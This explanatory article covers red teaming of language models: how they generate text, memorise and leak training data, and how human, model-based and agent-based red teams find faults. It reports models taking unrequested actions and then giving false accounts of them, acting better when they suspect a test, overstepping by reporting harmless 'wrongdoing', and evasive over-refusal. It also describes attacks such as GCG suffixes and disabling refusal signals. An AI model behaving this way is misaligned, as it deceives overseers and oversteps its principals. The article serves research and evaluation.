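# Red teaming, memorised training data and the unexpected outputs of language models

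## How a language model produces text, and three sources of surprising output

A language model is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It writes by estimating how probable each possible next word is and adding one word at a time to the text a user supplies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are language models that developers have trained further on conversation. Most of their output is unremarkable, but occasionally they describe something impossible, print a stranger's phone number or quote an expert who does not exist.

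The user's text, called the prompt, largely determines which of these things happens. Red teaming means searching for prompts that make a model produce unwanted output, so that developers can measure or fix the fault. The model being tested is called the target model. Much of the early evidence comes from one target model, GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### Predicting the next token

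Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words have their own token, and rare strings break up into smaller pieces. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that this lets the model assign a probability to any string, including strings that are not ordinary language, such as a phone number or a random identifier.

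The probability of a whole text follows from the probabilities of its tokens by the chain rule:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given". The probability of "Mary had a little lamb" is the probability of "Mary" at the start of a text, times the probability of "had" after "Mary", and so on up to "lamb". The rule is exact, so a model only needs to output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. GPT-2 can take up to 1,024 tokens into account.

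Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that came next at each point in the training text. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product above. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the perfect solution to this task would be to memorise which token follows every passage in the training set. Learning English and memorising a particular web page both lower the loss. Carlini (2020) explains in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* that a model will normally continue "Mary had a little" with "lamb", but might predict "wombat" if one training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times.

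### Choosing a token

To turn a model's probabilities into text, a program chooses a token from the list, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The rule for choosing, called the decoding method, affects the output. Suppose that after "Mary had a little" a model gives "lamb" a probability of 80%, "dog" 10%, "cat" 6%, "wombat" 4% and everything else 0%.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces "lamb" every time. Plain sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities and produces "wombat" on average once in 25 attempts. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws from those. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen threshold, so it keeps fewer tokens when one has most of the probability than when the probability is spread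 over many.

Temperature reshapes the whole list before the draw. The network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

where $t$ is the temperature. A value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities alone, a higher value flattens them, and a lower value pushes them towards greedy decoding.

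| Decoding method | lamb | dog | cat | wombat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sampling | 80% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 89% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, threshold 95% | 83% | 10% | 6% | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 54% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

*Probabilities for the invented example, rounded to whole percentages.*

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same output. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) also classifies beam search as deterministic. Beam search follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable.

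Some odd output comes from the decoding method. In sample texts from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), beam search got stuck in a repetitive loop. Plain sampling produced the non-word "umidauda", apparently as the name of a bird species. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, did better, although its text confused whales with birds. The paper attributes the loops to always maximising probability, and the gibberish to sampling from the long tail of tokens that each have very low probability under the model. A handful of samples is too few to measure how often either problem occurs, but the explanation is consistent with the numbers involved. A 50,000-token vocabulary has a very long tail, and plain sampling has several hundred chances to draw from it in a text of several hundred tokens.

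Decoding also affects how much a model copies. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in its training data. Greedy decoding recovered the speech. Plain sampling copied it at first, then drifted into text of a similar style, typically within 100 to 200 tokens. Even when a model has memorised a passage almost perfectly, plain sampling can seldom reproduce all of it. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 99%, sampling would get through 100 tokens without an error only 37% of the time, and through 200 only 13%.

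### Perplexity

To compare texts of different lengths, researchers average over the tokens. Perplexity is the usual measure:

$$\mathcal{P}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model might give the four tokens of "The cat sat down" the probabilities 0.1, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.2, in order. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −2.303, −3.912, −1.386 and −1.609, which add up to −9.210. Dividing by 4 and changing the sign gives 2.303, and the exponential of 2.303 is 10. This means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

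If each of the four tokens had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.11, close to the minimum of 1. A bizarre last word with a probability of 0.00002 would raise the perplexity from 10 to 100. Low perplexity therefore means that the model gave few of the tokens a low probability, as one would expect with a memorised passage. But "I love you" repeated forty times also has low perplexity, as Carlini and colleagues found when they sorted GPT-2's output by perplexity, so a low value alone does not show that a text was copied.

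### GPT-2 and WebText

GPT-2 is a family of four models with the same design and training data. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives their sizes as 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters. Because OpenAI feared misuse, it released the models in stages, with the smallest in February 2019, the next two in May and August, and the largest about nine months after the first. The two smallest often appear in the literature as 117M and 345M, which are older parameter counts that were wrong, according to the notes to OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository. "GPT-2" without a size usually means the largest model.

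The training data, WebText, came from web pages linked on Reddit, a site where users post links and vote on them. Radford and colleagues collected the pages behind 45 million links that had earned at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that somebody had found them worth reading. They extracted the text, removed duplicates and everything from Wikipedia, and left out links created after December 2017. That left slightly over 8 million documents, totalling 40 GB. OpenAI released only a subset of WebText, so outsiders have to search the web or ask OpenAI to find out whether a given sentence is in the rest.

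GPT-2's makers removed duplicate documents from WebText, but not text repeated within a page or shared between different pages. A line that appeared 300 times on one page therefore kept all 300 occurrences. GPT-2's makers told Carlini and colleagues that training made about 12 passes over the data, so training processed that line about 3,600 times.

Despite so much repetition, there was little overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new text of the same kind. Across all model sizes, the loss on the training data was only about 10% below the loss on pages that OpenAI had held back for testing, and Radford and colleagues concluded that even the largest model still underfitted WebText. A model can memorise some passages with little effect on these figures, because the loss is an average over millions of documents. If one passage in a thousand were learned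 perfectly, with a loss of zero, the average would fall by about a tenth of one per cent. Many people nevertheless took such figures as evidence that large models memorise almost nothing.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

In a loose sense, a language model memorises all the time. GPT-2 had to memorise spellings to be able to spell, and when prompted with "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", it supplies 94107, a correct postcode. Here, "memorised text" means more narrowly a training passage to which the model gives a higher probability than the passage's general predictability can explain. This excludes the postcode of a large city, which appears on countless pages, but can include a particular person's fax number, which does not.

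Extraction means getting a model to reproduce memorised text. Researchers often do this by supplying a prefix, the first part of a training passage, and checking whether the model continues with the suffix, the part that follows. The prompt must not contain the text the model is supposed to recall. Carlini and colleagues kept their prompts short for this reason, noting that a model told to repeat a sentence will do so, which would make every sentence in the world "extractable".

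Membership inference is the more modest task of predicting whether a given text was in the training data. The model doesn't have to reproduce the text, because the tester already has it and looks only at the probabilities the model assigns to it.

### Composed, copied or invented

Composed text is text that the model generates token by token without reproducing a particular source. Most of GPT-2's output is of this kind. Radford and colleagues had the model continue articles that were not in its training data, using top-k sampling with k = 40, and measured the share of eight-word runs that also occurred in WebText. The share was under 1% in most continuations, and over 30% of continuations had no such runs. The median for the real articles was 2.6%, so by this measure they overlapped with WebText more than GPT-2's continuations did. This measure again summarises many samples, so a rare long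 copy would hardly affect it. Composed text can still be very strange. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Such errors come from the model's failure to learn enough about fire, or from the decoding method, so developers can work on them with further training or a different sampling rule and don't need to remove any documents.

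Copied text is training text that the model has memorised and reproduces. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, describe how a short snippet of web text led GPT-2 to print the work address, email, phone and fax numbers of a real man, whom they call Peter W. The problem was that every detail was accurate. Ordinary improvements in training don't solve this, because a model that predicts its training data more accurately may well reproduce such text more faithfully. Carlini recommends starting with the data, by keeping sensitive pages out or training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the model. A developer can also block output that matches a known source.

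Invented text looks copied but has no source. A June 2026 post by Josh Richman on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page lists five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Richman treats them as a product of AI-written news, although his phrase "hallucinating or fabricating" allows that a person may have invented them. False phone numbers can arise in the same way. A model trained on thousands of phone numbers assigns high probability to the right format, and when it has no particular number to reproduce, the decoding method still picks a digit at every position. Deleting training data cannot help, since no page contains the error. Checking the claim against an outside record can help, as can keeping the model away from questions where truth matters. OpenAI chose the latter for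 GPT-2. In the model card, which Hugging Face quotes, it warns that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and says it does not support uses that need the text to be true.

One passage can come from more than one of these sources. Carlini and colleagues found a GPT-2 sample that began as a news report of a real 2013 murder, then named one of the victims of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the murderer. Both pieces of information came from unrelated documents in the training data, but the model generated the false accusation that connected them. Someone who checked only the fragments would have concluded that the whole passage was copied.

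A model that gives a wrong phone number has not necessarily invented it. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish engineer, Fernando, who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from strangers trying to reach a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. When Fernando could trace where they had got his number, it was mostly from Google's Gemini Flash, and in one case from ChatGPT. Random digits would be unlikely to match the same private number repeatedly, especially in two companies' products. A web page that wrongly lists his number would explain the pattern better, but the calls don't prove that such a page exists.

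Many chatbots now search the web while answering, so they can return real information that they have not memorised. When Novak, in *ChatGPT gave out my address and phone number*, asked several chatbots for the phone number of a Matt Novak, one of them ran a search and returned real numbers, including that of a different Matt Novak in Los Angeles. Correcting an error in text that a chatbot has looked up means fixing the page or the search tool, since retraining the model would change little. GPT-2 had no search tool, so when it printed Peter W's fax number after a prompt that did not contain it, the number came from the model's parameters.

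## Choosing prompts that bring out atypical text

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ different prompts of ten tokens, so testers can't try them all, and the prompts they choose limit the faults they can find. Prompts taken from ordinary web pages show what could happen to a user who means no harm. People who set out to provoke a model get worse output from it, but hiring them costs money and they often repeat themselves. A second language model can write hundreds of thousands of prompts, and some newer programs use the target model's answers to improve the next prompt.

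### Half-sentences from the web

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), an early test of GPT-2, drew its prompts from 100,000 sentences in the OpenWebText Corpus, a public imitation of WebText. The researchers scored each sentence with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so they took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale instead of sampling at random. They cut each sentence in two and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt.

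They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using nucleus sampling. The smallest GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs made little difference, which suggests that much of the toxicity didn't depend on those words. Further training on non-toxic documents reduced toxicity much more.

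| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Listed words blocked | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |

*Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, from Gehman and colleagues.*

The 48% is the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If all these prompts were equally risky, a toxicity rate of 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce that figure. Half of the full sentences sampled scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but only about 22,000 of the first halves used as prompts did, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be openings of toxic sentences. Random harmless sentences from the web would probably have led to toxic text less often.

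Even so, the prompt mattered. CTRL, a model that can imitate different kinds of source, was much less toxic than the others when set to imitate Wikipedia and given no prompt. With the non-toxic prompts, it produced toxic text 44% of the time by the same measure, almost as often as GPT-2. The researchers also found 327 prompts that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation from every model they tested, including the modified ones. Some of these prompts were themselves toxic. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of", which people on the web often finish with a swear word. A model trained to predict the next token on web pages can learn to finish it the same way.

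Anyone can run a fixed set of prompts again on another model and compare the results. But the set can't include the follow-up questions a person would ask after a promising answer.

### People paid to provoke a model

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers for the AI developer Anthropic. The workers held open-ended conversations with an assistant, without knowing which model it was, and tried to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn they saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a fault and gave Anthropic training data. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

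The assistant came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types. The plain model had only one example conversation in its prompt to make it act as an assistant. The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third type used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model wrote 16 answers and a second model, trained on the workers' choices, picked the two least harmful. The fourth type used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the assistant itself to write answers that the second model scores highly.

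In 38,961 attacks, the RLHF models became harder to red team as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. This result is based on the second model's harmlessness scores, which RLHF had trained the assistants to do well on, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type, so people may not have found the larger RLHF models harder to provoke.

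Rejection sampling looked safest at every size, although the largest RLHF model matched it on the harmlessness score. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive. An assistant that avoids every question will pass any test that counts only harmful answers, so such a test also needs to measure whether the answers are useful.

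The best evidence for using human attackers is the comparison between the plain and prompted models. The 14 examples had made a model noticeably less toxic in Anthropic's earlier tests on fixed prompts, but they made no discernible difference against human attackers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the RealToxicityPrompts openings may be less adversarial than a person who can change tactics during a conversation.

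The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, although reviewers often disagreed about what counted as success. In a sample of 1,000 attacks on two of the largest models, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical conduct such as lying and cheating. Attacks on this last subject succeeded more often than the others, perhaps because they were subtler.

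About 50 people made roughly 80% of the nearly 39,000 attacks, or some 620 each, so the search was less broad than it sounds. The workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one sentence with a word or two changed. Ganguli and colleagues checked that the most prolific workers had not distorted the comparison between models, but no statistical correction can make up for attacks that nobody tried. For example, the researchers saw no attack that asked for harmful code, although the models had learned from code as well as prose. Anthropic's staff also found a successful type of attack that was missing from the dataset.

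### Questions written by a language model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to write test questions for a chatbot that was also built on Gopher. A smaller classifier estimated the probability that each of the chatbot's answers was offensive. People had labelled the conversations used to train the classifier, but nobody had to write or read the individual test questions.

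The simplest version, zero-shot generation, gives the model no examples. The researchers gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone:" and the number 1, let it continue, and kept everything up to the first question mark. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. About 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves. Even if all of those had drawn offensive replies, more than a third of the offensive replies would have followed inoffensive questions.

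Few-shot generation adds examples. Before Gopher wrote a new question, the researchers put five earlier ones into the list, choosing them at random but strongly favouring those that had worked. If $r$ is the classifier's probability that a question's reply was offensive, the chance of choosing that question was proportional to

$$\exp(r/T),\qquad T=0.1$$

A question with $r=0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to go into the list as one with $r=0.1$. The new questions drew more offensive replies than the zero-shot ones. They were also about as varied, because the five examples kept changing.

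Perez and colleagues used supervised learning to make Gopher assign higher probability to the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They went through the data only once so that the model would not simply learn to repeat it. The resulting questions drew offensive replies about as often as those from few-shot generation but were less varied.

Reinforcement learning goes further. It starts from the supervised model, lets it write questions, and raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. The reward was

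$$R=-\log(1-r)$$

which is 0.7 when the classifier considers an offensive reply as likely as not, 2.3 when $r$ is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99. Text without a question mark received −3. Under this reward alone, the best strategy is to find one question that always works and ask it forever. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

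$$D=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p_0(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $v$ as the next token, and $p_0(v)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The penalty is zero when the two agree. It becomes large when the new model puts most of its probability on tokens that the old one considered unlikely. Training then minimised

$$\alpha D+(1-\alpha)L$$

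where $L$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the reward rises, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the lowest value tested, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, over ten times the zero-shot rate. But the model was repeatedly exploiting one weakness, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

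### Variety against difficulty

A high success rate can therefore mean that a method has found many faults or the same fault many times. Perez and colleagues measured variety by how much wording a question shared with its closest match among 1,000 others. None of the main methods had both the highest success rate and the most variety. Zero-shot questions were varied but seldom worked, while reinforcement learning produced questions that often worked but resembled one another. Zero-shot questions are more useful to a developer who wants a list of different faults to fix, but testing how the chatbot would withstand a determined attacker requires reinforcement learning.

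About 36% of the human-written questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from any model-based method. People seem to have relied more on insulting the chatbot or raising ugly subjects, while the models found more faults that a polite user could encounter. The chatbot's offensive replies included discriminatory jokes from its training data, insults to the user and sexually explicit remarks. Other questions in the study led it to produce memorised text and real contact details.

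Random generation also leaves gaps. In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) tried to plan the variety in advance. Developers first list the subjects, text formats and parts of the world that matter for their product. A program then combines entries from the lists and has a language model write a prompt for each combination. In a demonstration, 41% of the resulting prompts named a region from a list of keywords, compared with under 2% of the prompts in Anthropic's human dataset and none of those from an adapted version of Perez and colleagues' method.

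This comparison favours AART because the keywords came from AART's own demonstration. It also counts words in prompts, not model failures. The main benefit is that gaps become visible. For example, five regions accounted for 53% of all mentions, an imbalance a developer could correct by changing the lists.

### Working backwards from an output

The methods described so far involve writing a prompt and observing the output. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead chose an output first and trained a second model, the investigator, to find a prompt that would produce it.

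It is hard to find a prompt that produces a given answer, but a single run of the target model is enough to get its answer to a prompt. The researchers therefore ran the target on ordinary prompts, recorded its answers, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for each desired output, and the researchers trained it to favour the ones that made the output more probable.

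The investigator soon discovered that it could write "repeat after me" followed by the desired text. Carlini and colleagues had excluded this kind of success from their tests of memorisation, and it is equally uninformative here. Li and colleagues dealt with it by training in rounds and changing the reward each time:

$$R_i(x,y)=\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p_{i-1}(x\mid y)$$

The first term is the log-probability that the target model produces output $y$ after prompt $x$. The second contains $p_{i-1}(x\mid y)$, the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would have written the same prompt, weighted by $\lambda$. After a round with many "repeat after me" prompts, further prompts of that kind score low. In later rounds, the investigators found other approaches, such as supplying a heading or background from which the desired text followed naturally.

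This made the average prompt less effective. In a test on strings of ordinary web text, the mean log-probability score fell from −0.92 after the first round to −1.15 for all the rounds combined. But the score of the best prompt in each batch rose from −0.62 to −0.53. A varied batch can therefore be more useful than a uniformly strong one when a tester can try many prompts and keep the best.

The same approach can search for behaviour described in words. Li and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,600 descriptions of false answers based on common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual. They generated 25 prompts for each description and took the most promising. The method succeeded for 85% of the false answers and 81% of the disordered behaviours. An investigator with only the first stage of training reached 82% and 76%, so the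 later stages added a few percentage points.

Some of these successes are also debatable. In one, the prompt was a dramatic first-person account of being bitten by a vampire, and the target model replied with details of an enzyme in vampire saliva. The test, which used another copy of the target model as the judge, counted this as a false belief about vampires, but many readers would call it a continuation of the story.

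### Agents that hold whole conversations

Some behaviour takes more than one prompt to bring out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which produces text expressing apparent emotional distress, but only after several exchanges. Auditing agents are language models that run such conversations automatically.

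In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses language models to test other models. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to investigate. An auditor model plans the conversation, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools that the target model tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts so that people can read the worst ones first. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 of these instructions and found, among other things, deception, flattery and encouragement of users' delusions.

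In tests with Petri, some models also tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for. Some did this even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. To find out why, Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Reports became much rarer when the instructions no longer encouraged the model to act independently, and somewhat rarer when the company's leaders were not involved. *Propensity Inference* (2026) applies the same principle on a larger scale, with over 600,000 samples from 23 models and a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature. Prompts chosen this way can reveal the causes of a behaviour that a single transcript could only show to be possible.

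Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the set to 181 instructions and produced 362 conversations with each model. The newer models scored better than their predecessors on most measures. Grok 4 stood out for repeatedly taking actions that nobody had requested and then giving a false account of them. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often models misbehave, because they depend on how many of the instructions give a model the chance to do so.

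The update also dealt with a problem GPT-2's testers did not have. Many recent models write in their reasoning that the situation looks like a test, and may then behave better than they would with a real user. Anthropic rewrote its instructions and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together these changes reduced such remarks by a median of 47% in Claude models. But the more realistic scenarios hid the temptations so well that some models never came across them. A tester who saw only the lower scores could have mistaken this for good behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

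Whereas Petri explores widely, its companion tool *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) takes one named behaviour, invents many situations in which it might occur, and measures how often and how severely it does. Bloom's questions don't adapt to the model it is testing, and Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, measured how much this limits its results. They had a judge rate how strongly each conversation showed the behaviour, and converted the ratings to percentages. For encouragement of self-harm in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, one conversation per situation gave an average of 23.5%, and running eight and keeping the highest-scoring one gave 51.0%. When the auditor used earlier scores to revise its strategy, the average rose to 66.2% for about the same amount of computing.

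About two thirds of that improvement came from trying more often. Skapars and Manino's full tool also influences the target model's choice of words, so its results show what the model can produce, not what a user would usually see. The tool scored higher than Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. One of the eight, "goblin fixation", was harmless. It is a real quirk of ChatGPT, a tendency to bring up goblins in unrelated conversations.

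### Searching for rare behaviour

The largest public collection of such oddities is *WeirdChat*, which the research organisation Transluce released in July 2026. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for single prompts that led to unexpected answers. One method used the model's internal workings to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated and tested prompts in bulk. The researchers collected over 175,000 transcripts and grouped them into more than 1,300 patterns.

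Many of the patterns are merely strange. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and other models made up a name for the user. The model Inkling made a sexual suggestion in response to a question about cleaning grout. Other patterns are dangerous, including answers that encouraged self-harm or suicide when the prompts had not asked for this. The researchers say they don't yet have good explanations for these answers.

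An automated search will also exploit mistakes in the definition of its target. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the results and kept revising the definitions until the judge's verdicts matched theirs.

They then ran each kind of prompt many times. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others almost every time. The search had already selected these prompts because they worked, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users would meet the behaviours. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this objection to automated red teaming in general in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They fix a random method of producing prompts before looking for failures, which lets them attach a probability to what they find. They use it to study answers that run on far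 too long or repeat themselves. But their prompts are strings of tokens picked using random numbers, and they warn that the probabilities are not estimates for real use.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because either the model doesn't produce the behaviour or the search missed the right prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs.

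Kane and colleagues tested this without searching for a prompt. They trained the model briefly on examples of each behaviour, allowing only a small part of its parameters to change. They reasoned that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. When 5% of the parameters could change, the model's score for false claims about running code was 64% of its score when all of them could change. For both anger and drug recommendations, the figure was 0%. This agrees with the search, and it is useful evidence because Kane and colleagues' own test prompts had shown no sign of the false claims before training. But the method needs examples of the behaviour to train on, so a tester must already suspect a particular fault.

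## Judging the outputs and estimating how common they are

A search for faults produces many conversations, and a person or a program then has to decide which of them are failures. The measured failure rate depends on that decision as much as on the model. It also depends on the prompts, so the rate in a test may be very different from the rate in ordinary use.

### How far human judges agree

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let their crowdworkers decide what it meant. To find out whether other people would have decided the same way, they took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers rate each one on the workers' scale from 0 to 4. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

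$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of pairs of raters who gave the same rating, and $P_e$ is the share that would match if everyone rated at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Agreement among the original attacker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success. Leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55 at most. Some of the increase from the yes-or-no scale is unsurprising, because on the full scale Fleiss's kappa counts ratings of 3 and 4 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 0 and 4.

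Suppose the raters called 35% of attacks successful, as the workers did across the whole dataset. Two people guessing in those proportions would agree 54.5% of the time ($0.35^2+0.65^2$). A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that two raters agreed about 77% of the time, so they would disagree almost a quarter of the time about whether an attack had worked.

More raters would not necessarily make the judgements more accurate. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their workers knew enough chemistry to judge instructions for making methamphetamine. Raters without that knowledge could all agree that a useless recipe was dangerous.

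### What an attack success rate measures

Most red-teaming papers summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 such papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the attempts.

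The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters by having different judges assess the same replies. They ran two attacks on two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 520 harmful requests from a public dataset, which gave 2,080 replies. One attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The other disables the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. Eight automated judges assessed every reply, and one of the researchers labelled the 1,040 GCG replies by hand.

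| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

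*Success rates of the GCG attack according to the hand labels and five of the eight judges, from Wan and colleagues. Kappa here is Cohen's version, which compares each judge with the hand labels.*

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of them unsuccessful attacks. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies hand-labelled as successes. High overall agreement can therefore hide frequent disagreement about the few replies that determine the success rate.

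The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. The hand labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look more robust, mainly by missing 14 replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look less robust, mainly by flagging refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The scoring rule also affected the results. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

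These labels came from one person applying one definition, so they are a point of comparison, not the truth. Larger differences appeared whichever judge was used. Under all eight judges, the attack on the refusal signal had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's. Attack success rates can establish a difference that large, but a three-point gap between two papers with different judges means very little.

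### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 replies labelled by hand as unsuccessful, a false positive rate of 2%. That rate was tolerable in this test, where about 5% of the attacks succeeded and 45 of Llama Guard 3's 65 flags were correct, but it would be much less tolerable for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

If 100 out of 100,000 replies showed a behaviour, a classifier with a 2% false positive rate would wrongly flag 1,998 of the other 99,900. Even if it caught all 100 real cases, fewer than one in 20 flags would be correct, and the apparent rate would be 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate of 0.1%. The same error can affect claims that a model has memorised a passage.

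Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the tester knows the false positive rate very precisely. An estimate of 2% based on 992 replies has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the 0.1% rate the tester wants to measure.

It is safer to have people check the flagged replies, as Perez and colleagues recommend for inaccurate classifiers. In the example, people would read 2,098 replies instead of 100,000. Perez and colleagues consider missed failures the worse problem, since people who check only the flagged replies won't see them. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more failures but gives people more false alarms to read.

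### One model, many failure rates

A perfect judge still couldn't give a model a single failure rate. The rates of offensive replies that Perez and colleagues measured, 3.7% and over 40%, came from the same chatbot and the same classifier, and only the questions differed. In general,

$$\text{failure rate}=\sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

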